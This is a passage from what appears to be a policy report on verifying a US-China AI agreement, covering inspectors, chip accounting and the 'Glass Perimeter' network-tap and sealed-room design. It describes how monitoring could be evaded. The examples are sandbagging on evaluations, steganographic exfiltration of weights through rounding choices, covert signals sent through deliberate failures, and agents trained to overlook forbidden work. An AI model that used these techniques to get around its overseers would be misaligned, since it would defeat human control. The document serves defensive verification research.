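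A host that wants approval has a reason to make its model do badly on tests of general ability. Harack and colleagues list this tactic, known as sandbagging, among the open challenges in evaluating models. Scher and Thiergart also consider the science of such evaluations immature. The two governments would have to agree on how large an increase in ability is too large, and on which research counts as a step toward AI that improves itself. Nobody has proposed a sign of forbidden AI research as clear as the second-stage length that identified an SS-20 missile.

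Inspectors with read-only access also can't enforce anything themselves. A Chinese inspector who found that an agent had been working unsupervised for a week could report it to Beijing, and Beijing could complain to Washington, which has authority over the company. Any dispute over the finding would also go through the two governments (see "Disputed findings, third states and shared institutions").

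### Physical access in place of unfinished technology

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had similarly argued that physical access to data centers can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, engineers could locate chips by measuring how long each one takes to exchange signals with servers around the world. This would probably require new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Inspectors could instead start right away by visiting the data center, counting the chips and installing cameras.

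Temporary access to code can help in the same way. A chip's electricity use is a poor guide to what it is computing, especially if the host is trying to disguise the work. Inspectors who have seen the code can match electricity measurements to known jobs and interpret later measurements better.

The paper acknowledges that its argument assumes strong political will on both sides. Most of the methods it surveys also need years of research before anyone can use them, according to the paper. Replacing a device with a person exposes more of the host's information. A good device would show the inspecting side only whether the host had complied, but a person doing the same job sees the information used to determine that.

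### Finding projects outside the inspected companies

Inspectors inside a company can't see a project somewhere else. Choussat and Khoja would therefore require the leading chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the chips at declared sites and, as an extra precaution, study satellite images and electricity use.

Suppose the records show that three million chips went to one country, and inspectors find 99 percent of them. The missing 30,000 chips could complete about 37 runs of 10²⁵ operations in a year. Some may have broken down or still be in transit, but 800 chips are enough to complete one such run in a year, so inspectors could rule out a run only if their count were accurate to within about 0.03 percent. The method works much better for larger projects, because a run 100 times as big would take all 30,000 missing chips more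 than two and a half years.

Electricity use also reveals large clusters of chips more readily than small ones. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 30,000 chips in one place need 45 megawatts, which requires heavy power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Eight hundred chips need 1.2 megawatts, which a large office building could hide.

The sales records would also become less reliable as China makes more of its own chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that China could buy under license, while China tried to build up its own production, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Records of Chinese-made chips would come from companies under Beijing's authority, and American inspectors would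 need access to the chip factories to check those records.

Companies can also rent chips abroad. New American restrictions that month covered overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. An agreement between the United States and China would not by itself let inspectors into a data center in Malaysia or the Gulf.

### How much secrecy is left to lose

According to Choussat and Khoja, whole-lab inspection would do the companies little harm because their secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery.

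Harack and colleagues agree that protection is difficult. They expect states to learn some of each other's secrets through espionage, and they think that even a data center with no outside connections, closely watched by both sides, would be very hard to secure completely.

There is less evidence of what rivals have obtained. Mahmood, in written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, cites warnings that Google and Anthropic published in February 2026 about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Distillation shows that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through its ordinary use, but not that they have obtained the method or the weights. If anything, it suggests that they haven't, because a company that had the weights would have much less reason to collect answers.

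In November, headlines reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman linked to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called this a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised company secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The case settles little, but it gives an idea of how Congress might react to Chinese officers with accounts on an American company's computers.

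Even where secrets leak, a spy learns less than an inspector would. A spy may get some files without knowing whether they are complete or current. An inspector could read the latest code, see which experiments had failed, and ask the engineers why others had worked. Knowing about the failures would save a rival from repeating them.

Missile inspections carried less of this risk. An American inspector who measured an SS-25 canister could not remove the missile, and the measurements were not much help in building one. But an inspector at an AI company can remember a training method that takes half a page to describe. A model's weights are too large to remember but easy to copy. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes.

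The loss would matter less while an agreement lasted, because a rival that had learned a better training method could not legally use it for a forbidden run. If the agreement collapsed, the rival would keep the knowledge. The United States would probably have more to lose, since Bessent wants American companies to keep what he calls their technological lead.

Choussat and Khoja weaken their own case by suggesting that if a country refused or ended inspections, the other side could still slow its rival with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. A host that expects this will worry that inspectors are learning where an attack would do the most damage, which is the conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

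### What to do about an inspector's memory

Harack and colleagues studied how people could check secret AI data without carrying it away. They would rely on automated checks as far as possible ("Checking data centers with each side's own equipment") and call in human assessors when a check gives a worrying result or the inspecting side raises a challenge. Assessors could also fill in while engineers develop the automated checks.

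In this design, the assessors work at a data center in neutral territory, and both sides monitor its hardware, staff and security. The host must agree to each piece of data an assessor sees. When an assessor finishes, both governments receive one bit, a yes or a no. A thousand such judgments would contain about as much information as 20 words of text.

Because the assessors would still know what they had seen, Harack and colleagues suggest barring them from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards. For the most sensitive cases, they consider having assessors live and work for years in places without outside communications, with the host checking that they stay isolated. They think this would be unworkable in most situations, but a state and its assessors might accept it to save an important agreement. Assessors could look at the most sensitive material early in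 their service and do less sensitive work for the rest of their isolation.

Microsoft and Huawei have set precedents for a milder form of inspection by letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But these companies wanted governments to trust products they were selling, and could choose what to show. An inspector with access to the whole lab would see research that the company did not intend to share with anyone.

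These restrictions don't fit mutual inspection very well. A ban on working for any state would exclude a rival's officer, and an assessor who may tell Beijing only yes or no can't explain the evidence to it. A rival's own inspector is attractive largely because the inspecting government hears directly from people it trusts. These rules remove much of that advantage and make the assessor much more like a neutral auditor.

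### Following the work of AI agents

The proposal relies on inspectors being able to look over employees' shoulders. Watching employees becomes less useful as AI agents do more of the work. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and each writes 50,000 words of records a day, for a total of a billion words. An inspector who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so 100 inspectors could read 1.2 percent of the total.

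Random reading works better than that percentage suggests. If 20 of the agents are doing forbidden research, the 100 inspectors have a 21 percent chance of opening at least one of their records on a given day, and a 91 percent chance within ten days. But the inspectors also have to recognize the research when they read about it. If they do so in only one of every ten such records, the chance of finding it within ten days falls to 21 percent.

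Agents may also divide a project into pieces that look harmless, such as a small change to a program or a routine test. Human researchers can do this too, but they usually have to explain the project to each other. Agents can receive the plan in a single instruction, and inspectors might have to find that instruction to make sense of the pieces.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use AI to search the records, either the company's own agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust. The company could train its agents to overlook certain projects, so they are a poor choice for finding its violations. An outside system would need access to everything the company wrote, so the host would want to ensure that it could not send secrets to the inspectors' country. Rival states have had the same dispute over measuring equipment, but neither side can take an AI model apart and inspect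 it like a circuit with 500 parts.

Harack and colleagues doubt that people can add much to what their tools find in the largest files, such as training data or a complete model. They expect human judgment to be more useful for small documents, such as a company's plan for running a model. They also warn that human oversight is harder to expand than oversight built into hardware.

Strict limits on unsupervised agents would make the inspectors' job easier, because they could check that people had approved each important step instead of having to follow every action. But the inspectors are supposed to verify those same limits, and if a company breaks them, the volume of agent work grows just when inspectors most need to understand it.

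### Military and intelligence computing

Whole-lab inspection covers AI companies, but armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI chips too. The data on those chips might include targets, intercepted messages or plans for a war against the inspecting state. A government is unlikely to show these to a rival's officer, even for a few minutes.

Inspectors could count the chips at a military data center, much as New START teams counted covered warheads. But to find out whether those chips were training a forbidden model, they would need information about the computations.

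If the agreement exempted military computing altogether, a host could move forbidden training to its military data centers. An exempt site with 800 chips could complete one training run of 10²⁵ operations a year. Euratom's members could accept a similar exemption because they were not trying to stop France from having nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI training could not include one, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous in a military data center.

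Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that some agreements will have to cover it. They expect states to be able to verify compliance with rules for data centers after about five years of serious effort, using automated checks that keep the data hidden. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. They advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors don't have to enter a military base to see a data center.

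### Who would do the inspecting

The INF Treaty allowed each side 30 resident inspectors at one plant. If each worked 40 hours a week, about seven were on duty at any time. That was enough to measure railcars at a gate, but one AI company may have several offices and many data centers.

The best inspectors would be engineers who have trained large models themselves, but the US government would struggle to match their pay. Most US civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The restrictions that Harack and colleagues propose would make recruitment harder still, because inspectors couldn't work for the best-paying employers for years after leaving the job. Without such a ban, an inspector might go easy on a company in the hope of working there.

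Governments could borrow engineers from their own companies, much as ABACC borrows part-time inspectors from the nuclear industry. An engineer from a Chinese AI company would know where to look in an American one, and weapons scientists had a similar advantage with the Black Sea measurements. But the engineer would also understand which of the American company's methods were worth copying, so the host would have the most reason to reject the most capable inspectors.

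The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is one possible source of American inspectors. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year to evaluate Chinese AI models and estimate how far they lag behind American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). A draft spending bill in the House of Representatives would also have the government develop ways to verify possible international agreements. Testing models from outside is useful preparation, but finding a hidden project inside a company takes different skills.

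The National Security Agency (NSA) has people who know how to search computer systems. The New York Times reported that the White House was considering having agencies such as the NSA review AI models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank critical of the idea. But the NSA is an intelligence agency, so Beijing would expect its officers to collect intelligence. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency, has experience organizing inspections, but mainly of weapons.

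In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration of China has the most obvious regulatory experience. It manages the registries where companies must file public AI services after a security assessment, according to carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. Much of that system is meant to control information, so the agency's officials may know more about what a chatbot is allowed to say than about how a laboratory trains one.

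Inspectors also need visas. Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had money for more inspectors in China but could not send them because the Chinese government had not issued visas for ten drug inspectors and seven food inspectors. They would have inspected drug and food producers, which are far less sensitive than AI laboratories. An AI agreement would need a deadline for issuing visas, like the INF Treaty's deadline for responding to a list of inspectors.

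### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of the AI arrangements that the United States and China announced in 2026 provides for inspectors. After Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators on both sides took over most of the coordination. They already met regularly, but they are not arms control specialists.

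On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

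The two governments described the same agreement in different terms. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and told reporters that both leaders had agreed to use that name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The difference does no harm in a dialogue, but inspectors would need both governments to use the same definitions.

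An incident channel lets each government decide what to tell the other, so it is not verification. If an American company lost control of a model and Washington did not report it, Beijing would learn nothing from the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

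The two sides planned another round of the dialogue for November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary based partly on conversations with people involved in the talks, listed three likely topics: defining and grading serious risks, settling which incidents a government must report and how soon, and discussing how to include more countries. It did not mention inspections. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

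Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on minimum guardrails. According to Bessent, the presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how it would check this, and a real check would require access to some of their most secret computer systems.

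Neither government appears to have published results from a separate November round of the dialogue. On November 24, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Shared rules on this would give inspectors something to check, but the two governments would still have to agree to admit the inspectors. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce.

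## Checking data centers with each side's own equipment

An inspector who has read an AI company's code can't be made to forget it, so several researchers propose that rivals send their own computers instead of people to inspect secret data on site. These computers would read everything, but only hashes and verdicts could leave the building, and the host could check every outgoing message.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the most detailed plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published the working draft in June 2026. The plan is nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' electronics exchange data only through glass fibers. Nobody has built the whole system yet, though many of the parts are commercially available.

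### Glass instead of a shared chip

American and Soviet engineers never found a complex electronic device that both governments could trust, and modern chips make the problem worse. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a flaw by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change adds no circuits, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it.

Cankaya therefore has each side rely only on computers from its own suppliers, instead of seeking a chip that both sides trust. The two share only parts simple enough for both to inspect. The most important of these is the optical splitter, made by fusing two glass fibers so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no electronics, so engineers can examine it under a microscope. If they have doubts about a splitter, they can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

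A splitter gives both sides the same signal. Other optical parts let light through in only one direction, so a side that receives a copy can't send anything back over the link.

### One answer, from the chip to the record

Suppose the United States and China agree that only approved models may answer customers' questions, and China uses its own equipment to check an American data center. Questions enter and answers leave the data center over a fiber link. A Chinese tap, a device that copies passing traffic, sits on this link. Stock exchanges already use commercial taps to record trading, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 of them in Frankfurt.

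The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and calculates a hash of each group. It treats a customer's answer and a file transfer the same way, which keeps its circuits simple and leaves fewer places to hide a flaw. The two sides must agree exactly what goes into each hash. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, an engineering company working on such devices, mentions three options: the whole packet, the packet without some of its address information, or only its contents.

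A splitter on the outgoing fiber sends a copy of the hashes to the American host. The host has its own copy of the traffic, so it can calculate the same hashes and compare the two sets. They would differ if the tap's output also contained a stolen secret.

A malicious tap could still send correct hashes while hiding a message in the brightness or timing of the light. To prevent this, the host converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it with its own laser, on its own schedule. Because the host could then alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Chinese tap for comparison.

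The host keeps the readable traffic and writes a list of which hashes belong to which answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data center with 100,000 chips would produce 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year in the least efficient format. Storing that would take 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data center.

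A hash does a poor job of hiding a short message. If the tap hashed every token separately, Chinese engineers could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look up each hash from the tap. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens into each hash, which leaves too many plausible combinations to try.

### The sealed room

Later, the Chinese side picks a random sample of hashes. The host must then bring the stored traffic for that sample, the model weights and a record of how the chips ran the model to a sealed room inside the data center. The room contains at least three computer systems from different supply chains, including one trusted by the United States, one by China and one by a third party. Splitters feed the same data to all of them.

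Each system first hashes the traffic and compares the result with the tap's record, so the host can't substitute a more innocent conversation. It then reruns the question on the same model and checks whether the answer matches. It also checks that the model is on the approved list, and it can run other software, including AI, to look for forbidden uses.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips that neither side might fully trust. Each side therefore uses a small, simple computer to control the chips. This computer sends them the question but not the recorded answer, so a corrupted chip can't pass the test by copying that answer.

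The systems compare their verdicts, and a message leaves only if they agree. The message normally contains just the hashes they checked. If the systems find a violation, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data. Both sides see the message as it leaves.

If the systems disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. A Chinese system that had read the weights could leak information about them by failing on purpose, since each failure could signal one bit to Beijing. The two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

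A failed check also doesn't prove that the host cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and software has bugs. The agreement won't last if the inspecting side treats every error as a violation, but excusing every error would let the host disguise cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya wants both sides to measure normal error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate, but doesn't specify the procedure. The third party's system may show investigators where to look first, though a system that disagrees with the other two isn't necessarily wrong ("Disputed findings, third states and shared institutions").

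### What 300 checks a day can show

If a share p of all outputs breaks the rules, and every check recognizes a violation, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So 300 clean checks, like the 300 training-log entries in the first example, let the inspecting side be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the outputs are violations. Lowering that figure to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean checks. The same 300 checks work about as well for a billion outputs as for a million, so the size of the data center makes almost no difference.

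The method is much weaker against rare violations. Cankaya uses the example of a company with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day:

| Share of outputs that are forbidden | Forbidden outputs a day | Chance that 300 checks find one in a day | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 170 million | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 million | 26% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 170,000 | 0.3% | 67% |
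| 1 in a million | 17,000 | 0.03% | 10% |

A host could thus produce 17,000 forbidden outputs a day and have a 90 percent chance of getting through the year undetected. The inspecting side would need about three million checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of them within a day, and twice as many if the software in the sealed room recognized only half of all violations.

How much this matters depends on the rule. If the agreement is meant to keep an unapproved model from replacing the approved ones, 17,000 answers out of 17 billion matter little, but if it forbids help with biological weapons, a single answer may be too many. Random sampling therefore works well for checking limits on how much of something a host does, but poorly for checking bans on single acts.

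The inspecting side can improve its odds by using the host's list to focus on suspicious kinds of work. A cheating host would label its forbidden work as something routine, but a false label is also a violation, and checks in the sealed room can detect it. The inspecting side can also reopen old records when it has better software, so a cheating host has to guess what future checks will detect.

### Messages hidden in permitted traffic

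The tap records what enters and leaves the data center, not what the chips do. It is meant to make it hard for a host to get the results of a secret job out, but it doesn't directly stop the host from running one. The host's best way around the tap is to hide the results in ordinary answers.

AI chips round the numbers they calculate with, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Occasionally this changes the next word of an answer, so an honest rerun may not match the original. If the checkers accept such small differences, a dishonest host can choose among the acceptable words to encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this can hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

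To fix this, the host would record the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together, so that the rerun in the sealed room can repeat every rounding step exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a small model, but the program was a proof of concept and was not optimized for speed.

Packets also carry technical details, such as port numbers, which a host could use to encode a message. The design adds a gateway that overwrites these details with random numbers. If one side picked these numbers alone, it could encode a message in them too, so both sides contribute. Each side's device commits to a number, for instance by sharing its hash, and then both devices reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.

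A host could still fake breakdowns and encode a message in the points at which answers stop. At normal failure rates, it could send only about 1,000 bits a day this way. Sending out a one-terabyte model would take millions of years, but the result of a secret experiment might fit into a few bits.

Cankaya suggests two ways to look for secret jobs inside the building. The inspecting side can compare the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. It can also fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it. If the machine has deleted some of the data to make room for a secret job, it must fetch them from somewhere else, and the inspectors may be able to detect the delay. Engineers have not yet shown that they can measure such delays well enough to tell one server's memory from another's.

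### Why training is harder to re-run

Answering customers' requests involves billions of short jobs, and the computers in the sealed room can repeat any of them separately. Training is one long job in which each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To check part of the training, the computers have to start from the weights saved at the beginning of that part and repeat every step up to the next saved copy.

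A run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 of the chips from the first example lasts about 700 hours, or 29 days. If the host saves the weights every hour, checking one hour of the run takes 10,000 chip-hours, which would occupy a sealed room with 100 such chips for more than four days. Checking seven of the 700 hours would take about a month. If the host had used forbidden data in 1 percent of the hours, those seven checks would have about a 7 percent chance of finding it. Saving the weights more often would make each check shorter, but the host would have to store many more copies of a very large file.

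Training is also harder to record than answering questions. A few hundred chips can answer questions as a self-contained group, so a tap only has to cover the group's link to the outside. During training, chips throughout the cluster exchange results after every step, over internal links that carry far more data. The inspecting side must either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap those internal links. Cankaya thinks taps there would probably have to record random samples of the light, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work well enough at those links' speeds.

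Harack and colleagues see a real possibility that future training methods will need much less communication between groups of chips. This would make it easier to record what passes between the groups, but also easier to spread a secret training run over several small sites.

Checks on ordinary use still limit training indirectly. If the records and reruns show that a chip spent nearly all day answering customers' questions, it had little time left for a forbidden training run.

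### Two recorders, two keys and a shared building

Harack and colleagues raised the idea of paired recorders in 2025 as an open question. They asked whether two or more independently designed systems could make the same record if the two sides could not agree on a single device to trust. Only the host's system would keep the readable data. They also suggested adding a system from a credible third party, which could alert everyone if the records differed.

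Paired recorders apply the principle of distributed trust to machines. To falsify the record unnoticed, someone would have to make both systems produce the same false hashes, and the governments that supplied them have opposed interests. The arrangement fails if the two systems share a weakness, such as the same imported chip or the same piece of free software. Cankaya therefore wants the systems to come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

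Harack and colleagues also describe double encryption, which checks a model before the host can use it. Suppose an American company finishes training a model on hardware that locks all outgoing weights with two keys, one American and one Chinese. The locked file goes to a separate data center for testing, and neither side can read it on the way. If the model passes, China hands over its key and the company can open its own copy. China can't open the file because it never receives the American key.

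This gives the company a strong reason to clear up any doubts quickly, since it has paid for a model it can't yet use. It also gives Beijing something close to a veto, because China could withhold its key to delay an American product. A host would be unlikely to accept that risk without a deadline or a way to appeal. The scheme also depends on hardware that locks every copy, since the second key is useless if the company can take an unlocked copy out by another route.

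The tests would take place in a jointly verified data center, the kind of building where Harack and colleagues would also have human assessors work. A neutral state or an international institution would control the building. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Because an attacker might seize the building, each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data.

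Cankaya would rather put the sealed room inside the host's own data center, so that secret data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. This lowers the host's risk of theft but raises the inspecting side's risk of tampering, and every monitored data center needs its own guarded room. A single building in a neutral country balances the two risks better and leaves fewer rooms to protect, but the weights have to be sent there.

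Rivals could also use a shared building for ordinary AI work. Harack and colleagues suggest that the rivals could gradually move more of their chips to neutral territory, in step with each other. A state that left the agreement would lose the use of those chips, which would make its promise to stay more believable. The researchers think construction could begin right away, but they know of no public solution that would secure such data centers against the most capable states. They call developing these data centers, or finding that they are infeasible, a major crux for AI verification.

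### The people these machines still need

People must still check the building, even though machines can replace the inspectors who would read a company's data. One unrecorded cable that bypassed the tap would make all the hashes useless. Cankaya's design therefore requires constant monitoring of who enters the data center, which devices they touch, how the cables run, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. The sensors would send the inspecting side only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen splitters and other shared parts.

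This work resembles the gate duty at Votkinsk more than the reading of employees' messages. It is also a large assumption in both designs. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring out of theirs, and Cankaya's draft treats secure installation of the equipment as a separate problem. Neither design helps find a data center that the host has not declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, each meant to give largely independent evidence. Three use technology: security features inside the AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three are whistleblower programs, national intelligence, and interviews with staff.

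Interviews need someone from the inspecting side to ask the questions. Taps and sensors also need visiting engineers, because both sides have to vet the devices and make sure they stay in the right place. Security features inside the chips would probably require fewer visits, but specialists would still have to compare sample chips with the agreed design. Whistleblowers can report without an inspector on site, though they need a safe way to do so and protection afterwards, and intelligence agencies work without the host's permission.

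The technical layers could provide more precise evidence, but according to the paper, hosts could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work if loyal employees lied. An agreement that had to start soon would therefore rely mostly on people, though the technical layers could take over some of their work later.

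### Compared with a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. The host's own computers would prove that each sampled answer came from the approved model, and no Chinese machine would have to read the weights. Cankaya keeps this as a second option if proofs become practical enough.

The draft's estimates of computing overhead are based on zkLLM, a 2024 system. It needed 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The same chip could run the model on those tokens in less than half a second, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

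With sampling, even proofs this slow require few chips. At that speed, one chip completes about 108 proofs a day, so a hundred chips, or 0.05 percent of those at the 200,000-chip company in the earlier example, complete about 10,800. If all the proofs are valid, the inspecting side can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the outputs break the rule. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects to need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, assuming that the computation per proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size far beyond the models tested.

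The measurement is more than two years old, so proofs may well be faster to produce now. According to a survey of proof systems that Cankaya cites, specialized hardware should make proofs 10 to 100 times faster.

These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so the computation in the proof differs slightly from the one that produced the answer. Standard proofs also reveal how the model's layers are arranged, which a company may want to hide. Researchers have found a way to conceal this for a type of network common in image recognition, but Cankaya mentions none for large language models. Training is also harder to prove than the computation behind an answer.

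A proof also covers only the computation it certifies, so the inspecting side would still need a tap to see which other answers left the building, and guards to confirm that everything passed through the tap. With proofs, the host could therefore avoid having a rival's computer in the same room as its weights, but it would still have to accept the rival's tap on its cables.

### If the cryptography fails

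All these designs rely on cryptography that somebody may one day break, and the damage would depend on which part broke. Harack and colleagues expect their methods to still work once quantum computers arrive, though newer algorithms would have to replace some of today's.

The most important component is a secure hash function, which makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. If a host could make such pairs, it could send out a forbidden answer and later submit a harmless one with the same hash to the sealed room. The harmless answer would still have to pass the rerun, so the host would also need a believable question that produced it. This makes the fraud harder, but a broken hash function should still be replaced.

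Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash algorithms, so that a false file would have to match every hash. The two sides should do this from the start, because the inspecting side doesn't have the readable traffic and could not calculate new hashes for the old records if its only algorithm failed. The host would then have to run the entire archive, up to 1,260 petabytes for each year, through equipment that both sides could check.

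The taps sign their hashes so that nobody can invent a record later or deny a real one. If someone learned to forge the signatures, each government could still trust its own copy of the hashes that passed through the splitter. But convincing a third state would be much harder, because it would see two different records and have no reliable way to tell which was genuine.

Double encryption would fail more permanently, because anyone who had copied an encrypted file could open it if they later broke the encryption, even years after the agreement ended. Cankaya's sealed room avoids this danger by keeping the data in the building. Zero-knowledge proofs also depend on cryptographic assumptions, and if those failed, a host might be able to forge a proof that looked valid. The rerun in the sealed room would still work, because it repeats the computation.

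It also matters who first learns of a weakness in a hash algorithm. In an agreement between the United States and China, Beijing would have to consider that an American company might find one and Washington might keep it secret for a while. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese laboratories. The two sides could reduce this danger by each choosing one of the hash algorithms, so that the record would stay reliable as long as either algorithm remained secure.

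## Disputed findings, third states and shared institutions

If the United States and China each choose a hash algorithm, both can rely on the record of what passed through a data center, but they can still disagree about what it means. Suppose the agreement limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations, and Chinese inspectors find that an American company made three runs of 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspectors conclude that these were parts of one forbidden run, but the company says they were separate experiments.

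### Settling a disputed finding

Part of this dispute is factual. If the second run started from weights that the first had produced, the runs were connected, and a computer with access to the saved files can check this. The two governments could run the check at a data center in neutral territory. Harack and colleagues suggest building several of these in different jurisdictions, so the two sides can get more than one independent check after a red flag or a political challenge. If each data center gave a wrong answer 1 percent of the time, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. This assumes that their errors are unrelated, but if all three used the same faulty program, they would give the same wrong answer. Having several sites also prevents any one host country from demanding favors by threatening to close the only one.

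The rest of the dispute is about the rule. The second run may have reused only a small part of the first model. A computer can measure how much, but somebody has to decide how much reuse turns two runs into one. In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, examine how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. A promise to avoid dangerous research is too vague to check, but the parties can check a promise that no run will start from the weights of an undeclared run. The more of these claims they agree on in advance, the less a judge has to decide, though they can't foresee every new training method.

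The missile treaties left unforeseen cases to commissions in which both governments had to agree. Arbitrators could decide instead, as they can in most disputes between Euratom and the IAEA, but the United States and China would have to accept in advance that they might lose a case about national security. They might find it easier to accept a panel of outside experts that gave only an opinion, which the host could ignore. Other governments could then consider that opinion alongside the two rivals' claims.

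### Governments that did not inspect

Two states can't stop AI development by themselves, so they need other states to accept the same limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that without global enforcement, a halt by the United States and China would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The other states would be giving up a valuable technology on the word of two powers that might be cheating, or might have agreed to overlook each other's cheating.

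In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong similarly complains that other countries have little reason to be convinced when American institutions test AI models for safety by American standards. Dong would prefer tests that third parties run and others can repeat, but acknowledges that verification can't remove politics. Repeatable tests are a good way to establish what a model can do, because a laboratory in Brazil or India could run them too if it had access to the model. They help less in establishing what a company did with its chips last March, which a third state can check only if it has the original records and a reason to think they are genuine.

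Taiwan is particularly difficult because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims the island. Chinese officers could hardly inspect those factories as representatives of a foreign state. The draft agreement cites a precedent from nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. The draft proposes that Taiwan accept routine and challenge inspections under an AI agreement in a similar way. An agency's inspectors could probably enter Taiwanese chip factories without anyone having to settle who governs the island.

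### From two states to ten

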